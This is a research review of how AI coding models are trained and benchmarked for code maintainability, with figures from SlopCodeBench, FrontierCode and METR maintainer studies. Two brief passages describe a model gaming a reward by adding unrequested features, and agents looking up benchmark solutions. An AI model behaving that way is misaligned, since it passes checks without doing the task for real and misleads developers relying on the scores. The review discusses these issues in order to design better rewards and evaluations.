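Some published methods already use parts of this idea. *CODESKILL* rewards a piece of advice by how much it improves another model's results. *CODESKILL* first runs that model four times on each task without the advice and uses the average score as the baseline. That model doesn't learn during training, so any improvement must come from the advice or from chance. The same approach could work for code, with a fixed model making the later changes.

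Kadam also describes MaintainCoder, a set of cooperating agents whose code was tested by changing the requirements after the program was finished. Given up to five tries at each new version, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 62.5% of versions when it started from MaintainCoder's code and 59.5% when it started from code written the ordinary way. MaintainCoder doesn't retrain the model, but its test could supply a training reward.

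Developers would need to change a benchmark such as SWE-CI before using it this way. Chen and colleagues derive each new requirement from the current state of the code. Two attempts at the first round would therefore lead to different second tasks, and comparing them would no longer control for task difficulty.

A model could also game this reward. If the next change is usually a new file format, the model might learn to add support for ten formats nobody has asked for. The later changes would succeed, but the program would be full of unused code. To prevent this, developers would need to vary the follow-up tasks, including some that remove or replace features, and include some programs that never change again.

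### What AI companies report

AI companies publish little about whether they train for maintainability and whether such training works. Kadam reviewed reports on models from 2025 and 2026 and found none that gave figures for complexity, code smells or style violations. The closest common measure is FrontierCode, for which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all report scores. Mistral has published blind human ratings of coding quality, and OpenAI has reported how often a model makes unnecessary edits.

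These are measurements of finished models. A high FrontierCode score could come from training on code quality or from a better understanding of the task, since a change that doesn't work scores zero.

Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team describes training steps meant to improve code quality but not how they affect maintainability. To show that effect, a company would have to publish results for two versions of a model that differ only in those steps.

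### The cases for optimism and scepticism

One reason for optimism is that models seem to learn a quality easily once the reward includes it. REAL's success rate on both standards also rose with model size, from 29.1% to 52.4% to 62.0%. When Kadam trained Gemma 4 31B with the same method, its Pylint score on a single attempt rose from 6.83 to 7.59 out of 10. The untrained model needed three attempts to reach 7.58. Yao and colleagues judged maintainability with MyPy rather than Pylint, so the model seems to have learned something slightly broader than how to satisfy MyPy. Training also happens only once, while sampling three times triples the compute for every task.

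The strongest evidence for scepticism is that the gains mostly vanish when the measure is only loosely related to the training signal. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied an analyser. The properties that analysers count also may not be the ones that matter later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found that changes in behaviour best predicted trouble, and better tests might catch those changes but a limit on complexity wouldn't.

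The sceptics have the stronger case against analyser rewards as a way to teach design. Their evidence is less relevant to rewards based on later changes, or to a judge that reads a whole project. It also comes largely from small tasks, and a dozen lines of code are too few to show whether a model has learned to divide a program into sensible parts. The trained Gemma models were too weak to show this on larger tasks. A more informative experiment would train a model that can already build the programs in SlopCodeBench, then compare its hidden-test results and the effort needed for later changes before and after training.

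## Whether newer models write better code

Maintainers would accept more of the code that newer models write, but a large part of that gain comes from the code working more often. There is less evidence about the structure of whole programs, and the results vary by company. On SlopCodeBench, successive OpenAI models wrote code that was much less complex and repetitive, while successive Anthropic models did slightly worse. Most of these comparisons also change the harness along with the model, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from training.

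### Maintainers' verdicts, 2024 to 2025

In a March 2026 study, METR estimated trends across five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. It fitted one straight line to the models' test scores and another to their acceptance rates, adjusted for how often maintainers reject human code. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). If the true trends were the same, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

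Acceptance still rose quickly. Without the adjustment, the gap between the two trends was 15.5 points a year, and the two figures fit together only if the yearly gains were roughly these:

```text
test scores                +28.0 points
acceptance, unadjusted     +12.5 points   (28.0 − 15.5)
acceptance, adjusted       +18.4 points   (12.5 / 0.68, or 28.0 − 9.6)
```

Acceptance can also rise more slowly than test scores without the passing code getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half the changes that pass the tests. If an agent's test score goes from 30% to 60%, its acceptance rate goes from 15% to 30%, which is half the gain. In METR's data, adjusted acceptance was on average a little over half as high as test scores, but it rose about two-thirds as fast. The share of passing changes good enough to merge may therefore have grown slightly.

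The trend is too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the gap shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. On Sphinx, acceptance rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than test scores, but on scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster.

A later release date doesn't guarantee tidier code. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing changes from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models did almost equally well on the tests. Sonnet 4.5 had the best code quality of the three, but GPT-5 had the worst, even though it came out after Opus 4.

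### Successive models on SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues tested several generations of model from the same companies with the same basic prompt. Lower is better for erosion and verbosity:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Fully correct checkpoints | Correct without earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% | 20.9% |
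| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.7% | 18.9% |

Erosion and verbosity both fell by about a third between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5. The largest drop came between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, even though the share of fully correct checkpoints fell slightly. GPT-5.5 then got clearly more checkpoints right, but its erosion and verbosity were almost the same as GPT-5.4's. The improvement in structure therefore doesn't seem to be a by-product of making fewer mistakes.

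By contrast, Kimi K2.6 got more than twice as many checkpoints fully right as K2.5, but its code was more eroded and more verbose. Newer Anthropic models did slightly better on the new requirements introduced at each checkpoint, but their structure scores also got worse.

Anthropic's rise of 0.06 in erosion from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 could be chance. Erosion typically varies by about 0.2 between checkpoints, so if we treat each of the 36 problems as one observation, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.045. The rise is only slightly larger than that, while OpenAI's fall of 0.24 is more than five times the standard error.

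These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so a lower figure could mean that the model wrote a better first version, that its code got worse more slowly afterward, or both.

Newer OpenAI models also responded more to instructions about quality. The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by about a third for GPT-5.3-Codex and by more than half for GPT-5.5, whose code had less erosion to begin with.

### Later models under a different set-up

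Chapados and colleagues ran newer models on the same benchmark in November 2026. When the agents got only a general reminder about code quality after each edit, average erosion was 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna. Compared with the earlier table, Anthropic would seem to have almost eliminated erosion, and OpenAI would seem to have lost most of its progress.

The two studies differ in too many ways for that comparison to be valid. Orlanski and colleagues sent no reminders, ran each model in its own company's harness and set no limit on cost. Chapados and colleagues ran all their models in the Oh-My-Pi harness and allowed a million tokens per checkpoint. They also measured the final program instead of averaging over checkpoints, and excluded the agent's test code.

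Their runs without any message, in which Haiku averaged about 0.43 and Luna 0.83, are closer to the earlier study. But both are cheaper models, which can write messier code than the flagship of the same generation. In the earlier study, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini had an erosion of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4.

Comparisons within the November study are safer because both models had the same harness, prompt and token limit. Haiku and Luna are both recent models, yet the code they wrote differed more in structure than code from several generations of one company's models did.

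Chapados and colleagues describe pass rates on SlopCodeBench as near saturation, which seems to conflict with a best result of 14.8%. The two figures count different things. Chapados and colleagues use the share of hidden tests that the final program passes. Orlanski and colleagues count a checkpoint only if the program passes every test. A program that passes 97 of 100 tests scores 97% by the first method and nothing by the second. The second is very demanding when there are many tests:

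```text
constructed example

chance of passing each test          0.98
chance of passing all 100 tests      0.98^100 = 0.13
```

One bug often breaks several real tests, so the chance of passing all of them would be somewhat higher than if the tests were independent. Newer models probably also pass more tests than those in the earlier study. But a model can pass a high share of tests on average and still pass every test at very few checkpoints.

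### FrontierCode scores and the change of version

Lu and colleagues report that in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode's Main set, the 100 hardest of its 150 tasks, with 34.3%. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6%. Cognition had replaced version 1.0 of the benchmark with version 1.1 between the two results, so the 20.3-point difference may not come entirely from better models.

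*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on version 1.1. That is 12.2 points higher than its score on the earlier version, and only 8.1 points separate it from Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, one difference is that version 1.1 gives zero to runs it flags for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. That rule can only lower scores, so other changes must have made the benchmark easier for Opus 4.8.

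Scores on version 1.1 alone still show progress at most companies:

| Company | Main set, version 1.1, older model to newer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 38.5%; Opus 4.8: 46.5%; Opus 5.5: 54.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 43.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 53.3% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 Code: 30.1%; Kimi K3: 44.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6: 48.0%; Grok 4.7: 47.6% |

Two large improvements on FrontierCode followed Opus 4.7, whose code was heavily eroded on SlopCodeBench. But the two benchmarks reward different things. A FrontierCode task requires one change to an established project, where the agent can follow the existing design. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so a model can raise its score just by making fewer mistakes.

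In October, Cognition released version 2.0 and scored eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
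| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The lower scores don't mean that the models got worse. In version 2.0, the reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers lower scores even if each one is no harder to clear:

```text
constructed example

chance of clearing each blocker      0.95      0.85
chance of clearing 7                 0.70      0.32
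chance of clearing 10                0.60      0.20
```

The weaker agent loses over a third of its successes and the stronger one about a seventh. This may partly explain why the gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8.

Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Maintainers care about this, but it mainly affects whether the program behaves correctly. An agent could fix both bugs by pasting the same code twice, and would lose points for that only if the rubric also had a criterion about duplication.

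Cognition's comparison can't show a trend on version 2.0, because it doesn't include more than one generation of any model. It is also from 27 October, so it doesn't cover later releases such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Thirteen current models

Kadam compared thirteen models current in 2026 and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and more secure code. For example, in single attempts, Claude Opus 5.5's code had about a fifth fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than code from the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. Efficiency, meaning how fast the programs ran and how much memory they used, didn't improve with capability.

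This is some evidence that models write tidier code as they improve in general. But the thirteen models were all available at about the same time, and they differ in size, company and training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one company improves its model. On SlopCodeBench, Kimi K2.6 was far more capable than K2.5 but wrote messier programs.

Task size may explain the difference. Clear names and simple logic matter a lot in Kadam's short tasks, but a model can improve at both and still put too much into one function when it builds a whole program over several checkpoints.

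Earlier evidence is less encouraging, even for small programs. Kadam mentions a preprint in which Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, found "no direct correlation" between how often a model's code passed its tests and how many issues the passing code contained.

Security also improved as models became more capable, yet the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real projects.

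### Which habits have improved

The clearest improvement is in avoiding oversized functions, at least among OpenAI's flagship models up to GPT-5.5, which also became less verbose. They may copy less code too. The share of duplicated code in GPT-5.5's work on SlopCodeBench was about half that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an early version of the benchmark, but the problems changed between versions, so this is only weak evidence. Newer models also divide programs into modules more often without being told to, though not always, as Lyu and colleagues saw.

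Nobody seems to have tracked most of the other habits across model generations, including hand-written parsers, needless guards, dead code, unsaved scripts and interface code in strings. Ma and colleagues measured how often agents rewrite existing helpers, but they tested only recent models. A FrontierCode rubric could penalise any of these habits, but a single overall score doesn't show which ones became rarer.

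It is also unclear whether newer models' code is easier to change later. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both tested this, but they used different models, tasks and scoring rules, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. A direct test would have the same agent do the same follow-up tasks on programs written by older and newer models.

The evidence is weakest for non-standard tasks. METR's maintainer reviews and FrontierCode both cover changes to existing projects. SlopCodeBench is the only one of these measures that requires the agent to choose a design, and its results range from a large improvement to a slight decline from one model generation to the next.

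### Training, harness or prompt

A newer model may score better because of changes to the harness it runs in rather than to the model itself. Orlanski and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so the prompt can't explain OpenAI's improvement. But they ran the models in each company's own harness, and OpenAI may have changed the standing instructions or tools in Codex between releases. FrontierCode has the same weakness, since its models run in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

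METR's study avoids this problem because all five models ran in the same harness, so the reason Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Opus 4 must lie mostly in the model itself. The reason could be better training data, rewards for quality, or a better understanding of a project's conventions, but the study cannot show which.

The effect of training is easier to see in Cognition's own models, because the models they were trained from are public. Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, which raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 30.1% to 42.3%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that similar training from Kimi K3 raised the score from 44.2% to 50.0%. Both starting models had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on the stricter version 2.0, so the gain doesn't depend on the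 older criteria.

The reward for SWE-2 has no separate term for code quality:

```text
reward = success − λ × cost

success = 1 if the attempt succeeds, otherwise 0
cost    = what the agent's run costs
λ       = size of the penalty, set for each level of reasoning effort
```

With a penalty of 0.05 per dollar, for example, a successful run that costs $2 gets a reward of 0.90 and one that costs $4 gets 0.80. A hack and a clean design get the same reward if both succeed at the same cost. A penalty on cost might even discourage an agent from searching a project for functions it could reuse. At medium effort, SWE-2 did look around less, typically taking 18 steps to start editing compared with 48 for SWE-1.7, yet it scored higher on FrontierCode. Cognition attributes this to better judgement about which parts of a project matter.

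This appears to show a success-based reward improving code quality, contrary to the argument that such rewards don't measure it, but the interpretation depends on what counts as success. Cognition added instructions to its training tasks and repeatedly tightened the automatic checks, some of which may cover more than whether the code works.

The higher FrontierCode score may also mean that the code works more often, not that it is better written. SWE-2 gained 4.5 points over Kimi K3 on DeepSWE and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4, two benchmarks that test whether the agent completes the task. Its gain on FrontierCode was about the same size, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to make fewer mistakes. SWE-1.7 gained more on FrontierCode (12.2 points) than on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (8.8) or SWE-Bench Multilingual (4.3), but it also had more room to improve there. Cognition could resolve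 much of this uncertainty by running each model and its starting point in the same harness and publishing separate results for the behaviour and design criteria.
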